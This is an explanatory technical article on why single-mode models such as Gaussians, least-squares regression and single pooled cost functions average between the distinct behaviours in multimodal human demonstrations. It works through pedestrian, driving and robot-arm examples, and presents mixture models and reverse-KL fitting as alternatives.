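# Multimodal human demonstrations and the averaging bias of single-mode trajectory models

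## What are multimodal demonstrations, and where do the separate behaviours come from?

Learning from demonstration is a way of teaching robots and other control systems to do a task, using an algorithm that learns from sensor recordings of people doing it. Each recorded run is a demonstration. A set of demonstrations is multimodal when it contains two or more clearly separate ways of doing the same task. (Elsewhere in machine learning, "multimodal" describes data that combine several kinds of signal, such as images and sound.) For example, when people walk round a pillar to reach the other side, some pass it on the left and some on the right, but nobody walks through the middle.

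Gabbana, Toschi and colleagues (2022), in *Fluctuations in pedestrian dynamics routing choices*, recorded this scene at a light festival in Eindhoven in November 2019. They hung depth sensors above a walkway beside the Philips Stadium, where a support pillar splits the way in two, and tracked about 100,000 people. The right-hand path was almost straight. The left-hand path curved round the base of the pillar and was 6% or up to 40% longer, depending on where one measures. With fewer than ten people in the area, about 95% went right. Above that number, people began to use the left-hand path regularly as well.

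Suppose a program receives such tracks and has to steer a robot past the same pillar. Each track is a trajectory, a sequence of states (where the walker is and how fast he moves) and actions (what he does next). The program needs a policy, which is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each possible action, in every state. It can get one by imitation, which means fitting a probability distribution to the recorded behaviour and drawing new behaviour from it. In the simplest version, behavioural cloning, the program pairs each recorded state with the action that followed and learns to predict the action from the state.

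The alternative is to infer why people walked as they did. The program assumes that the walkers were trying to minimize a number called the cost, such as the time they spent plus a large penalty for touching the pillar. Recovering the cost from demonstrations is called inverse optimal control or inverse reinforcement learning. Much of the literature uses a reward instead, which is the cost with its sign reversed. Like the first approach, this one has trouble when the model can represent only one typical walk, because the best compromise between left and right tends to lead into the pillar.

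A cost function takes more work to learn than a policy, but it can carry over to a changed scene. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives a small example with human walkers. The experimenters fitted a distance-based reward to people crossing an empty floor towards a fixed goal. They then kept that reward and compared it with the paths of 16 volunteers who had an obstacle in their way. From the mismatch, their algorithm inferred which squares of the floor the walkers avoided. It found a central obstacle, but not every square of it.

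### The maximum entropy model

Any set of walks fits many costs. A cost of zero everywhere makes every walk optimal, so it "explains" the Eindhoven tracks as well as any other. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, calls the problem ill-posed for this reason, and presents the maximum entropy model as one answer to it. One first picks some measurable features of a walk, such as its length or its distance from the pillar, and requires the model to match the demonstrators' averages on them. Many distributions over trajectories do so. Among them one takes the distribution with the highest entropy, that is, the most spread-out one, which adds the fewest assumptions beyond the match. It turns out to have an exponential form, which *A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016) gives in terms of cost:

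$$P(\tau) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp(-c(\tau)), \qquad Z = \int \exp(-c(\tau))\, d\tau$$

Here τ is a trajectory and c(τ) is the sum of the costs of its steps. The partition function Z is the integral of exp(−c(τ)) over every trajectory that the system's dynamics allow, and dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to one.

Suppose there are only three possible walks. Passing the pillar on the left or the right has a cost of 2, and walking straight into it has a cost of 10. Then exp(−2) is 0.135, exp(−10) is 0.00005, and Z is 0.271. Each side gets a probability of almost exactly one half, and the collision gets about 0.0002. If the cost of the left-hand walk rises to 3, the right-hand walk gets 73%. The 95-to-5 split of a quiet evening in Eindhoven would correspond to a cost difference of about 2.9, the natural logarithm of 19. In *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*,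 Levine and Koltun (2012) likewise describe a demonstrator under this model as more predictable when the stakes are high and more random when the options are about equally good.

Z also prevents a cost function that is zero everywhere from scoring well. Such a function spreads probability evenly over every possible walk, which leaves very little for the recorded ones. To score well, a cost function must assign lower costs to the recorded walks than to the rest. Computing Z requires integrating over all possible walks for every candidate function. Levine and Koltun point out that the exact computation grows exponentially with the number of state dimensions, so in continuous control people approximate it.

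This form of the model assumes that the same actions always lead to the same trajectory. If the floor is slippery or the wind blows, a trajectory's probability also depends on things outside the walker's control. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) covers this case by multiplying the exponential by the probability that the environment produces the trajectory's states in response to its actions, and adjusting Z to match.

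### What counts as a mode

"Clearly separate ways" needs a definition. Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, supply one. Fix a state s and collect all the actions that demonstrators take in it. The data have K(s) modes there if these actions fall into finitely many sets C₁(s), …, C_K(s) with a positive distance between any two of them:

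$$\Delta(s) = \min_{k \neq k'} \mathrm{dist}\big(C_k(s), C_{k'}(s)\big) > 0$$

Each set is a mode, one valid way of acting in that state. When K(s) = 1, the behaviour is unimodal. A walker approaching the pillar head-on has two modes, while a walker already level with it on the left has one, so the number of modes can vary between states within the same task.

The definition is exact, but it does not by itself determine how many modes a set of recordings has. One large set can always cover all the recordings, and a finite number of recordings can always be split into single points, so someone has to decide which gaps matter. For unlabelled data, Datres and colleagues decide this statistically. They fit a smooth density to the actions and count its peaks, ignoring any peak with less than 2.5% of the probability.

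The number of modes also depends on how long a stretch of action one looks at. Jia, Feliciani and colleagues (2019), in *Experimental study on the evading behavior of individual pedestrians*, had 32 students walk one at a time down a corridor three metres wide with a panel in the middle. Some turned aside as soon as they entered, while others walked straight ahead for a while first. Two late turners who end up on opposite sides do the same thing over the first few steps, so their actions form one mode over those steps but two over the whole walk. Two pillars one after the other allow four ways through, as in one of the artificial navigation tasks that Datres and colleagues built.

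The same effect appears on a real robot. Datres and colleagues recorded 90 demonstrations of a surgical instrument grasping tissue beside a delicate spot, 45 on each side. They designed the task to have two modes, whereas most of the simulated benchmarks they examined came out close to one. Their method found an average of 1.47 modes per state when looking 10 steps ahead and 2.27 when looking 30 steps ahead. The second figure is above the true number of two, which gives an idea of the method's precision.

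Separate behaviours also arise in motion planning, where planners sort paths into homotopy classes. Two paths belong to the same class if one can be bent into the other without crossing an obstacle. *Topology-Driven Parallel Trajectory Optimization in Dynamic Environments* (2024) notes that these classes merge when the robot has passed an obstacle and split when a new obstacle comes within the planning horizon.

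### Modes and noise

Most differences in how people walk are not separate modes. In the corridor experiment by Jia and colleagues, walkers swayed from side to side by about 1.5 cm, and this hardly changed whether the panel was absent or 1.68 m wide. Sway produces continuous variation around a path. The panel, however, separated the paths into two groups. Even the narrowest panel was 42 cm wide, so people passing on the left were at least that far from people passing on the right, and no one walked in between. The maximum entropy model can represent sway without any addition, as small departures that are slightly less probable than the path they depart from.

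Early and late turning are harder to classify. Jia and colleagues divide their walkers into "direct" and "indirect", but people may start to turn at any distance from the panel. If the turning points are spread evenly, there is no gap between early and late turners, and so only one mode.

A more misleading kind of variation comes from pooling states that are only roughly the same. Suppose that everyone who approaches the pillar half a metre left of centre passes on the left, and everyone half a metre right of centre passes on the right. Each group has only one mode, but a researcher who pools both under "people approaching the pillar" will see two. Datres and colleagues guard against this by modelling how the action changes with the state within each neighbourhood before they count the peaks.

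### Three sources

Datres and colleagues list three possible causes of true modes: different styles among the demonstrators, equally good choices, and factors missing from the observations. Equally good choices can produce several modes even under a single cost function.

If a pillar stands in the exact middle of a walker's path, the routes to its left and right are equally long. *A Mathematical Model for the Behavior of Pedestrians* has the walker take the side with the smaller detour, or choose each side with probability one half if the detours are about the same. Every walker in the model wants the same thing, and the two modes come from the geometry. Similarly, a robot arm can often put its hand in one place with its joints in several different positions. The options need not be equally good. Levine and Koltun mention a skilled driver who takes every turn perfectly on a route that is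 longer than necessary. No small change would improve the drive, so it is a local optimum of the same cost function that the faster route minimises.

Modes can also arise because demonstrators have different intentions. An intention is the objective a demonstrator pursues, written as one cost function. *Target position and avoidance margin effects on path planning in obstacle avoidance* shows how strongly a goal can affect which side people choose. Participants walked round an obstacle to pick up an object from a bookcase. When the obstacle's two edges were equally far from the start, they passed on the right in 70% of cases with the object in the middle of the shelf, 95% with it on the right and 40% with it on the left. Pooling the walks towards the right-hand and left-hand objects without recording the goals would give a multimodal set in which each walker was minimising the cost for their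 own goal. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues, 2021) treats this as the normal situation when recordings come from several people. It assumes that each demonstration follows one of K intentions and that no label identifies which.

The remaining source is a cause that affected the demonstrator but is hidden from the learner. It may be an instruction, for example when an experimenter tells every other person to keep left and the recording contains only the steps. It may also be a habit. In *Crowd behaviour during high-stress evacuations in an immersive virtual environment*, pairs of people had to pass each other in a narrow virtual corridor, and they kept to the right in more than 95% of the trials. In the real-life experiment that this one copied, the figure was 81%. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the virtual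 experiment used participants from Switzerland and the real-life one used participants from France, but the experimenters attribute the preference to social convention. The preference is not universal. In *Waist rotation angle as indicator of probable human collision-avoidance direction*, people dodging a mobile robot went right only 43% of the time, with no significant bias, and the paper mentions regional driving habits as a possible reason for the rightward bias in earlier work. If recordings from places with opposite habits were pooled without noting the location, the data would have two modes and nothing in it to explain them.

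Other people can also be a hidden cause of separate behaviours. Gabbana and colleagues found that even with 20 people around the pillar, the longer path stayed empty about 10% of the time, which they attributed to people following one another. A data set that holds only each walker's own track doesn't show this influence.

The boundaries between the sources are not sharp. Gabbana and colleagues explain the Eindhoven traffic with one formula for everybody, in which the crowd minimises its total perceived travel time. To reproduce the observed split, they had to let walking speed and the perceived length of the detour vary from person to person. That variation can be seen as noise in a single cost function or as a range of slightly different cost functions.

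### Why the same data need different models

A hundred tracks, fifty on each side of the pillar, could come from a hundred people with no preference, from two groups of fifty with opposite preferences, or from fifty people told to go left and fifty told to go right. The tracks can be identical in all three cases, and so can the best-fitting probability distribution, which puts half its weight on each side.

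People's reasons for choosing a side matter when conditions change. If a barrier blocks the left-hand side, people who had no preference go right and are no worse off. People who wanted something on the left go right and then double back, or give up. People who were under instruction follow the next instruction. A program that only has to reproduce the recorded walks past the same pillar doesn't need to distinguish these cases, but one that has to predict people or serve them does.

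If the demonstrators had no preference, one cost function with two minima is the right model, provided that the fitting method accounts for both. Two groups with opposite preferences need two cost functions, because a single one fitted to both groups can describe a preference that nobody had. Bighashdel and colleagues use a mixture of maximum entropy models, in which each intention has its own reward, partition function and probability. If the demonstrators were following instructions, fitting a cost function would misrepresent obedience to an instruction to go left as a preference for the left. The best remedy is to record the instruction and add it to the state, after which each instruction has one mode. If the instruction is lost, the policy needs a latent code, an extra unobserved input, to stand in for it.

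Repeated recordings of the same person help to choose between these models, while more recordings of the same kind do not. Someone who goes left one day and right the next from the same spot, with the same goal and no instruction, is probably indifferent. If they always go left, they have a reason or a habit, and asking them or moving the goal may show which. This test is not possible with the Eindhoven data because the overhead sensors measure only depth, which protects people's privacy but makes it impossible to recognise anyone who came back for a second walk.

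## Why does a single Gaussian land between the demonstrated behaviours?

A Gaussian, or normal distribution, has one peak, located at its mean, and its variance sets how wide the peak is. The usual fitting method, maximum likelihood, chooses the mean and variance that give the recorded data the highest probability density. The mean chosen this way is always the average of the data, so when the recordings fall into two similar-sized groups, the peak lands between them, and more data will not change this.

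### What the fit keeps from the data

Take N people walking past the pillar. Let xᵢ be the distance in metres between walker i and the centre of the pillar at the moment of passing, positive on the right and negative on the left. Under a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², the logarithm of the likelihood is

$$\ell(\mu,\sigma^2) = -\frac{N}{2}\ln(2\pi\sigma^2) - \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i-\mu)^2$$

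Only the last term contains μ. Setting its derivative with respect to μ to zero gives μ = (1/N)Σxᵢ, the ordinary average. Setting the derivative of the whole expression with respect to σ² to zero gives the average squared distance from that mean. With several measurements per walk, the same steps give the mean vector and covariance matrix of the data. Statisticians call this moment matching. The fitted Gaussian retains only the mean and covariance, so information such as the number of groups in the data is lost.

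Now suppose the data come from K modes, where mode k has a share πₖ of the walkers, a mean μₖ and a covariance Σₖ. The fitted Gaussian then has

$$\mu = \sum_k \pi_k\mu_k, \qquad \Sigma = \sum_k \pi_k\Sigma_k + \sum_k \pi_k(\mu_k-\mu)(\mu_k-\mu)^\top$$

The first sum in Σ is the spread within the modes, such as the sway of people who all pass on the right. The second is the spread between the modes. The model adds the two, so it treats the gap between two routes as a very large sway.

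### The pillar in numbers

Suppose half the walkers pass a pillar of radius 0.5 m at +1 m from its centre and half at −1 m, with a standard deviation of 0.1 m within each group. The walkers' width does not matter here. A single Gaussian fitted to these positions has a mean of 0. Its variance is 0.01 from the spread within each group plus 1 from the separation between the groups, so its standard deviation is about 1.005 m.

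This Gaussian peaks at the centre of the pillar and puts 38% of its probability inside the pillar. Only 29% of its samples fall within 30 cm of the centre of either group, where practically all the real walkers were. Another 20% pass more than 1.3 m from the pillar's centre, farther than almost anyone went.

The single Gaussian is clearly a poor description of the data. A mixture of two Gaussians, one for each side, gives the recordings an average log-density of 0.19, against −1.42 for the single Gaussian. The difference of about 1.61 nats (natural-log units) per demonstration means that a typical recording is about five times as probable under the mixture. Over 100 demonstrations the gap is 161 nats, far more than any usual penalty for the mixture's three extra parameters. The problem is therefore easy to see when the two models are compared, but someone who fits only the single Gaussian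 gets the best one available, with no sign that it fits poorly.

The problem is harder to notice when the split is uneven. If 80% pass on the right, the mean moves to 0.6 m and the standard deviation falls to 0.81 m. The mean now clears the pillar by 10 cm, so a narrow enough robot that follows it gets past. But nobody walked there, since 0.6 m is four within-group standard deviations from the centre of the nearest group. A robot that samples from the Gaussian still hits the pillar about 36% of the time, only slightly less often than before. Even with the 95-to-5 split of a quiet evening in Eindhoven, 18% of samples would end in this pillar. The mean stays inside the pillar for any split more even than 75 to 25.

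### Regression gives the same answer

Many policies have no explicit Gaussian in them. A regression policy outputs one action for each state, and its training minimises the squared difference between that action and the demonstrated one. Bishop (1994), in *Mixture Density Networks*, worked out what such training converges to when there are plenty of data and the network is flexible enough. For a policy f, state s and demonstrated action a, the expected error splits into two parts:

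$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(s)-a)^2 \mid s\big] = \big(f(s)-\mathbb{E}[a\mid s]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(a\mid s)$$

The variance of the demonstrations does not depend on the policy, so training can only reduce the first part of the error, which is zero when f(s) equals the average demonstrated action in that state. In the pillar example, a policy that steers to the centre and crashes every time has a lower expected squared error (1.01) than one that always passes on the right (2.01).

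If the variance is held fixed, maximising the Gaussian log-likelihood above is equivalent to minimising the sum of squared errors. Bishop notes that least squares does not require the data to be Gaussian, but it cannot distinguish a Gaussian from any other distribution with the same mean and overall variance.

Changing the error measure only partly helps. A model trained on absolute error predicts the median instead of the mean. With the 80/20 split, the median is 0.97 m, which is a good place to walk. But when the split is even, every position between the two groups has an expected absolute error of about 1 m, so training barely favours the edge of the gap over its middle.

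### Why the fit doesn't choose a side

A Gaussian centred on +1 m with a spread of 0.1 m would describe half the walkers perfectly. Maximum likelihood rejects it because of how it treats the other half. To see this, it helps to write the fit in terms of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. With p for the distribution of the data and q for the model,

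$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \int p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,dx = \mathbb{E}_p[\ln p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_p[\ln q(x)]$$

The ln p term does not depend on the model, so minimising this divergence is the same as maximising the average log-likelihood of the data. Behavioural cloning does this for actions given states.

The integral weights every position by how often people walk there. If people often pass at −1 m and q is tiny there, the logarithm is large. If q puts probability inside the pillar, where p is practically zero, those positions add almost nothing to the integral. They raise the divergence only indirectly, by leaving less probability for the positions where people do walk. In the example, the Gaussian centred on the pillar has a divergence of 1.61 nats and the one that covers only the right-hand side has 99.3.

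Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, describe the same trade-off for a policy that steers round a tree, and note that the divergence becomes infinite if the model gives a demonstrated behaviour zero probability. They report that generative adversarial imitation learning, which trains a policy to fool a classifier that tries to distinguish its behaviour from the expert's, minimises a different divergence but also tends to steer between the modes.

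### Whole trajectories

So far the model has covered one number per walk. Robots need whole movements, and a common way to store them is a movement primitive, a compact and reusable description of an elementary motion such as a reach or a hit. Older kinds, as *Constrained Probabilistic Movement Primitives for Robot Trajectory Adaptation* (2021) points out, learn a single average of the demonstrations. Paraschos, Daniel and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilistic Movement Primitives*, replaced the average with a Gaussian distribution over trajectories:

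$$y_t = \Psi_t^\top w + \varepsilon_t, \qquad w \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_w, \Sigma_w)$$

Here yₜ holds the joint angles and velocities at time t, and εₜ is noise. Ψₜ contains basis functions, a fixed set of smooth bumps spread over the duration of the movement. The weights in w set how much each bump contributes, so a short list of numbers summarises a whole trajectory. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes computing one weight vector per demonstration and learning the distribution from those vectors.

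Because the trajectory is linear in w, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the trajectories point by point. For walkers who start and finish on the centre line, the average of the left-hand and right-hand curves is a straight line through the pillar.

The samples look more natural than this average, which can be misleading. The main direction of variation in Σ_w is the difference between the left-hand and right-hand curves, so a typical sample is a smooth detour to one side, of random size. But at the pillar its position follows the Gaussian already computed, so 38% of these detours are too small and go into the pillar.

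Modelling the whole movement has one advantage over choosing each action separately. Block, Jadbabaie and colleagues note in *Provable Guarantees for Generative Behavior Cloning* (2023) that people link their present actions to their past ones to stay on the side they have chosen. A robot that chooses a side again at every step may keep switching between left and right and hit the obstacle, even if its policy represents both sides correctly.

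### Steering a primitive through a via-point

Probabilistic movement primitives are popular partly because a user can require the movement to pass through a chosen point, called a via-point, and compute the adjusted distribution with a short formula. If the via-point is y\* at time t, with a tolerance Σ\*, the new mean is

$$\mu_w^{\text{new}} = \mu_w + \Sigma_w\Psi_t\big(\Sigma^* + \Psi_t^\top\Sigma_w\Psi_t\big)^{-1}\big(y^* - \Psi_t^\top\mu_w\big)$$

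The correction is the difference between the via-point and the current mean, multiplied by a matrix that spreads the change over the rest of the movement. Paraschos and colleagues present it as an advantage that the adjusted movement stays within the learned distribution. But when the demonstrations have two modes, that distribution includes paths through the pillar.

Suppose that halfway to the pillar the two groups are 0.5 m to either side of the centre line, again with a spread of 0.1 m, and that sway at this point is independent of sway at the pillar. The formula then predicts that the offset at the pillar is 1.92 times the offset at the via-point, with a standard deviation of 0.22 m. To condition a mixture of two Gaussians on the same via-point, we apply the formula to each component and then increase the weight of the component under which the via-point is more probable.

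| Via-point halfway to the pillar | Single Gaussian: mean offset at the pillar | Single Gaussian: samples that collide | Two-component mixture: offset at the pillar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m to the right | 0.96 m | 2% | 1 m |
| 0.2 m to the right | 0.38 m | 70% | 1 m |
| On the centre line | 0 m | 98% | 1 m to either side, half each |

A via-point in the middle of one group determines which side to take, and the single Gaussian then works almost as well as the mixture. Conditioning on a via-point on the centre line gives much worse results than not conditioning at all, because it removes most of the spread that had let samples pass round the pillar. The mixture requires a second primitive but little new mathematics. *Active Learning of Probabilistic Movement Primitives* (2019) learns mixtures of this kind and notes that the closed-form update relies on the weights being Gaussian, which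 they are within each component.

Averaging can still occur when the two routes are stored as separate primitives. Paraschos and colleagues also combine primitives by multiplying their distributions, which keeps the movements that are probable under both. On a simulated seven-link arm, one primitive passed through a point at 0.25 seconds, the other through a point at 0.75 seconds, and the product passed through both. But a left-hand and a right-hand detour have no movements in common. Multiplying two Gaussians at +1 m and −1 m, each with a spread of 0.1 m, gives one centred on 0 with a spread of 0.07 m, so practically every sample hits the pillar.

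### When averaging does no harm

In another experiment, Paraschos and colleagues had a robot arm shoot a hockey puck. They demonstrated ten straight shots over varying distances and ten shots at varying angles. A single Gaussian fitted to both sets produced shots that varied in both distance and angle. There were no obstacles, so a shot between two good shots was also good.

The average of the demonstrations is sure to be acceptable if the set of acceptable movements is convex, meaning that every blend of two movements in the set is also in it. If the set is not convex, the average may fall outside it, although the mean of 0.6 m in the 80/20 example does not. Even when the set is convex, samples from the Gaussian can fall outside it. For example, if an empty corridor with walls 1.5 m from the centre replaces the pillar, walking down the middle is fine, but 14% of samples from the Gaussian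 with a standard deviation of 1.005 m still land in the walls.

Whether a blend is acceptable also depends on which quantities the model averages. A two-link robot arm can often reach a point with its elbow bent either way. Averaging the two hand positions gives the right point, since they are the same, but averaging the joint angles gives a straight arm that reaches too far.

Averaging is also harmless when the modes are close together. If two equally common Gaussian groups have the same standard deviation, their combined density dips in the middle only when their means are more than two standard deviations apart. Otherwise it has a single peak at the midpoint, so the midpoint is the most common choice among the demonstrators, and the single fitted Gaussian is at most 41% wider than each group. In the pillar example, the groups would have to be no more than 20 cm apart, but they are 2 m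 apart.

These conditions concern movements, and averaging people's objectives is a separate problem.

### Reversing the divergence

The KL divergence is not symmetric, and swapping its arguments changes which Gaussian fits best. The reverse divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \int q(x)\ln\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,dx$$

The integral now weights each position by how often the model goes there. Going where no demonstrator went is very expensive, and leaving out a group of demonstrators costs little. For the even split at the pillar, the figures are:

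| Gaussian model | Forward KL (data to model) | Reverse KL (model to data) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 0 m, standard deviation 1.005 m | 1.61 nats | 18.2 nats |
| Mean 1 m, standard deviation 0.1 m | 99.3 nats | 0.69 nats |

The 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2, the penalty for ignoring half the data. Fitting by the forward divergence is called the moment projection or M-projection, and fitting by the reverse divergence is called the information projection or I-projection. *Information Maximizing Curriculum* (2023) rewrites the reverse objective as maximizing E_q[ln p(x)] plus the entropy of q, which means the model should go where the demonstrators often went while staying as spread out as it can.

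*Expected Information Maximization* (Becker, Arenz and Neumann, 2020) compares forward and reverse fits of a single Gaussian to a robot's joint angles. The robot must reach a target past an obstacle, and the demonstrations pass both above and below the obstacle. The forward fit hits the obstacle and misses the target, while the reverse fit drops one route and succeeds on the other.

Ke and colleagues argue that learning one behaviour is often enough, because a robot only needs one good way past the tree. That is reasonable if every demonstrated way is acceptable and conditions stay the same. If a barrier later closes the chosen side, the model has no alternative. Datres and colleagues make the same point about robot arms, where the discarded joint positions may be the only ones that avoid a new obstacle or respect a joint limit. The reverse fit is even less suitable for predicting people,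 because it treats a walker passing on the other side as nearly impossible.

The reverse fit does not necessarily settle on the more popular side either. With the 80/20 split, the reverse KL divergence is 0.22 nats for a fit on the right and 1.61 nats for a fit on the left. Both are local minima, so an optimiser that starts near the left-hand group can stay there. The robot would then go left even if that route were worse.

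The reverse divergence is also harder to compute because it requires the density of the demonstrations where the model's samples fall, and only the recordings themselves are available. Becker and colleagues train a classifier to distinguish the model's samples from demonstrations, since the output of a good classifier gives the ratio of the two densities. The general algorithm of Ke and colleagues also has to run the learner to see which states it reaches, which behavioural cloning does not require.

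### Inverse kinematics and mixture density networks

The averaging problem was known in robotics well before researchers studied it in large sets of human demonstrations. It arose in inverse kinematics, the calculation of the joint angles that put a robot's hand at a given point. A network that learns this calculation from examples is trained on several correct answers for the same point. Ghahramani (1994), in *Solving inverse problems using an EM approach to density estimation*, credits Jordan and Rumelhart (1992) with observing that the non-convex set of solutions puts a lower limit on the error of any direct least-squares method.

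Bishop tested this on a simulated arm with two links, 0.8 and 0.2 units long. He trained least-squares networks with between 5 and 30 hidden units on 1,000 random positions, and all performed about equally badly. The errors were largest where the elbow could bend either way. The two correct elbow angles always average to π, which is a straight arm, so the hand ended up at the outer edge of its reach. A larger network could not help, because the straight arm minimised the squared error.

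His remedy was to keep the network and change the meaning of its outputs. A mixture density network outputs the parameters of a mixture of m Gaussians for each input:

$$p(a\mid s) = \sum_{i=1}^{m}\alpha_i(s)\,\mathcal{N}\big(a;\,\mu_i(s),\,\sigma_i(s)^2 I\big)$$

The weights αᵢ are positive and sum to one. The identity matrix I gives each Gaussian the same width in every direction. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this density at the recorded actions. Since the weights depend on the input, the network can spread them over several Gaussians where there are several solutions and concentrate them on one elsewhere. With two Gaussians, Bishop's network reduced the root-mean-square error of the hand position from 0.0578 to 0.0053.

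A mixture density network still minimises the forward divergence, so it has to cover every mode, but it can do so with more than one peak. The averaging can return when a program reduces the distribution to a single action. Bishop notes that the mean of the mixture is exactly what least squares would have produced, so he used the centre of the Gaussian with the largest weight instead.

Ghahramani's experiment shows how much this choice matters. He fitted a mixture of 60 Gaussians to joint angles and hand positions from a three-link arm with a full reach of 2.5 units, then computed the answer in three ways. Taking the mean gave a typical error of 1.128, hardly better than the 1.211 of an ordinary least-squares network. Drawing a random sample from the mixture gave 0.247, and using the most probable Gaussian alone gave 0.134.

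The number of Gaussians also matters. Bishop writes that it should be at least the largest number of solutions for any input, and in his preliminary experiments a few too many did no significant harm. Becker and colleagues are less confident about mixtures, because the number of modes in real data is usually unknown and hard to identify. If people use three lanes and the mixture has only two Gaussians, one may have to cover two lanes, and its mean will then lie between them.

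## What does one fitted cost say when the demonstrators wanted different things?

Fitting a cost instead of a movement does not prevent averaging. If the demonstrators minimised different costs, a single fitted cost reproduces the average of their movements.

### The condition that ends the fitting

The usual cost is a weighted sum of features, c(τ) = θᵀf(τ). The vector f(τ) holds the trajectory's features, such as its total acceleration, and θ holds one weight for each. A positive weight means that the person tries to keep the feature low. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, brought the maximum entropy model into imitation learning. For N demonstrations, its average log-likelihood is

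$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln P(\tau_i) = -\theta^\top \bar f - \ln Z(\theta), \qquad \bar f = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tau_i)$$

The demonstrations enter only through their average features f̄. The partition function Z depends on the weights alone, and the derivative of its logarithm is

$$\nabla \ln Z(\theta) = \frac{1}{Z(\theta)}\int -f(\tau)\exp(-\theta^\top f(\tau))\,d\tau = -\mathbb{E}_\theta[f]$$

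where E_θ[f] is the average of the features over the trajectories that the model predicts. The gradient of the log-likelihood is therefore

$$\nabla L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_\theta[f] - \bar f$$

If the model's drivers accelerate more than the real drivers did, the next step raises the weight on acceleration. Fitting stops when the model's expected features equal the demonstrators' average features. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) gives the same condition in terms of reward. The log-likelihood is concave in θ, so no other θ fits better.

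Now suppose that the demonstrators fall into K groups with different costs, and that group k has a share πₖ of the demonstrations and average features f̄ₖ. The condition becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_\theta[f] = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k \bar f_k$$

The average on the right need not match any group's behavior. This is why Bighashdel and colleagues call the single intention a strong assumption of the method.

### Two preferred speeds

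Suppose half the drivers on a road prefer 20 m/s and half prefer 30 m/s, and each group's speeds vary around its preference with a standard deviation of 1 m/s. A simple cost for a driver who prefers speed m is

$$c(v) = \frac{\lambda}{2}(v-m)^2$$

where λ is the strength of the preference. Under the maximum entropy model, this driver's speed follows a Gaussian with mean m and variance 1/λ, so λ is 1 in both groups. Multiplying out the square gives a cost that is linear in the features v and v². A single cost fitted to everyone must match the averages of both, and therefore the mean and variance of the pooled speeds. The mean is 25 m/s. The variance is 1 from within the groups plus 25 from the gap between them, so λ falls from 1 to 1/26.

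The fitted cost has its minimum at a speed that nobody prefers, and it makes drivers look almost indifferent to speed. For a driver who prefers 20 m/s, the actual cost is 12.5 units higher at 25 m/s than at 20, but the fitted cost is 0.48 units lower at 25. The model also predicts that 16% of drivers will travel at between 24 and 26 m/s, when only about 3 in 100,000 do.

A car that minimises only the fitted cost drives at 25 m/s, which can be a reasonable compromise. If discomfort grows with the square of the difference, the average of the two groups' costs is ½(v − 25)² + 12.5, which is also lowest at 25 m/s. But this average has a strength of 1, compared with 1/26 for the fitted cost. This difference in strength matters when speed competes with something else. If fuel adds one unit of cost per m/s, each driver slows down by 1 m/s and the best compromise moves to 24 m/s. The fitted cost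 plus the same fuel term has its minimum at −1 m/s, so the car would not move.

An engineer could avoid this by fixing λ at 1 and fitting only the preferred speed. The car would then respond sensibly to fuel, but the model would predict that nearly everyone drives between 22 and 28 m/s, though only about 2% do.

The best compromise depends on how discomfort grows with distance from the preferred speed. Suppose the cost rises to 8 units at 4 m/s from the preferred speed and then stays there. Driving at 25 m/s then costs everyone 8 units, while driving at 20 m/s costs half the people nothing and the other half 8, an average of 4. Demonstrations near the preferred speeds give little evidence of whether the cost levels off, because people rarely drive more than 4 m/s from the speed they prefer.

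### A choice between two roads

Other features are binary. Suppose drivers choose between a free road and a toll road whose other features are equal, and the toll road costs a driver w units more. The maximum entropy model gives the toll road a probability of 1/(1 + eʷ). Drivers with w = +1 take it 27% of the time, and drivers with w = −1, who like its emptier lanes, take it 73% of the time.

With equal numbers of both kinds of driver, half of all trips use the toll road and the fitted weight is 0, the same result as if no driver cared which road they took. If three quarters of the drivers have w = +1, 38% of trips use the toll road and the fitted weight is 0.47, slightly below the true average of 0.5. This gap widens as preferences get stronger. The table keeps the 75/25 split, and its last two columns show the effect of a discount that makes the toll road 2 units cheaper for everyone.

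| True weights (75% / 25%) | Average weight | Fitted weight | Toll-road share now | Actual share after the discount | Share the pooled cost predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1 / −0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 49% | 88% | 88% |
| +1 / −1 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 38% | 79% | 82% |
| +5 / −5 | 2.5 | 1.08 | 25% | 29% | 71% |

In the last row, the discount hardly changes anything, because most drivers still strongly prefer the free road. The pooled cost treats the same data as if drivers had a mild preference that a discount of 2 would easily overcome. With this split, the fitted weight cannot exceed 1.10 (the natural logarithm of 3), however strongly people feel. At that limit, it reflects only the number of people on each side.

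The mixed logit model is a standard way for choice modellers to allow for differences in preference. As *MixDPO* (2026) explains, it draws the strength of preference from a distribution across the population, and the model with one fixed strength is the special case in which that distribution has no spread.

### When a pooled cost is a fair summary

For some purposes, a pooled cost only needs to describe the population, not each member, just as an average income does. Once fitting converges, the model gives the correct average for every feature in the cost. Separate costs would therefore not improve estimates of the mean speed or the share of trips on the toll road while conditions stay the same. The pooled cost also predicts well after conditions change if people differ only a little, as in the first row of the table.

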